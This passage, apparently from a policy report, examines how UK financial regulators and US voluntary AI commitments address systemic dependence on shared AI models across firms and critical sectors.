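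The Treasury had designated nine suppliers as critical third parties by 17 November 2026 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Four provide cloud services, and none is a specialist AI developer. Oversight covers only specific services to financial firms, and the regulators describe its purpose as resilience (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*). It is unclear how well this oversight would work for a model that stays online but gives wrong answers, since the duties are better suited to outages.

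The Mills Review for the Financial Conduct Authority addresses the problem more directly. Reed and colleagues quote its warning that changes in shared models "can affect multiple firms simultaneously" without being visible at any one of them. The review recommends that the authority use AI agents to supervise firms and look for patterns across them. Such a system could measure how much firms depend on the same model, but it is only a proposal. Reed and colleagues doubt that regulators have the expertise for this analysis and suggest that the major AI companies might have to do it. Microsoft, one of the nine designated suppliers, funded their research.

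#### The American commitments

The United States has relied on voluntary commitments. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These steps cover how each company manages its own models. Auditors could ask how many hospitals or power companies rely on a model, but the reported terms don't require it.
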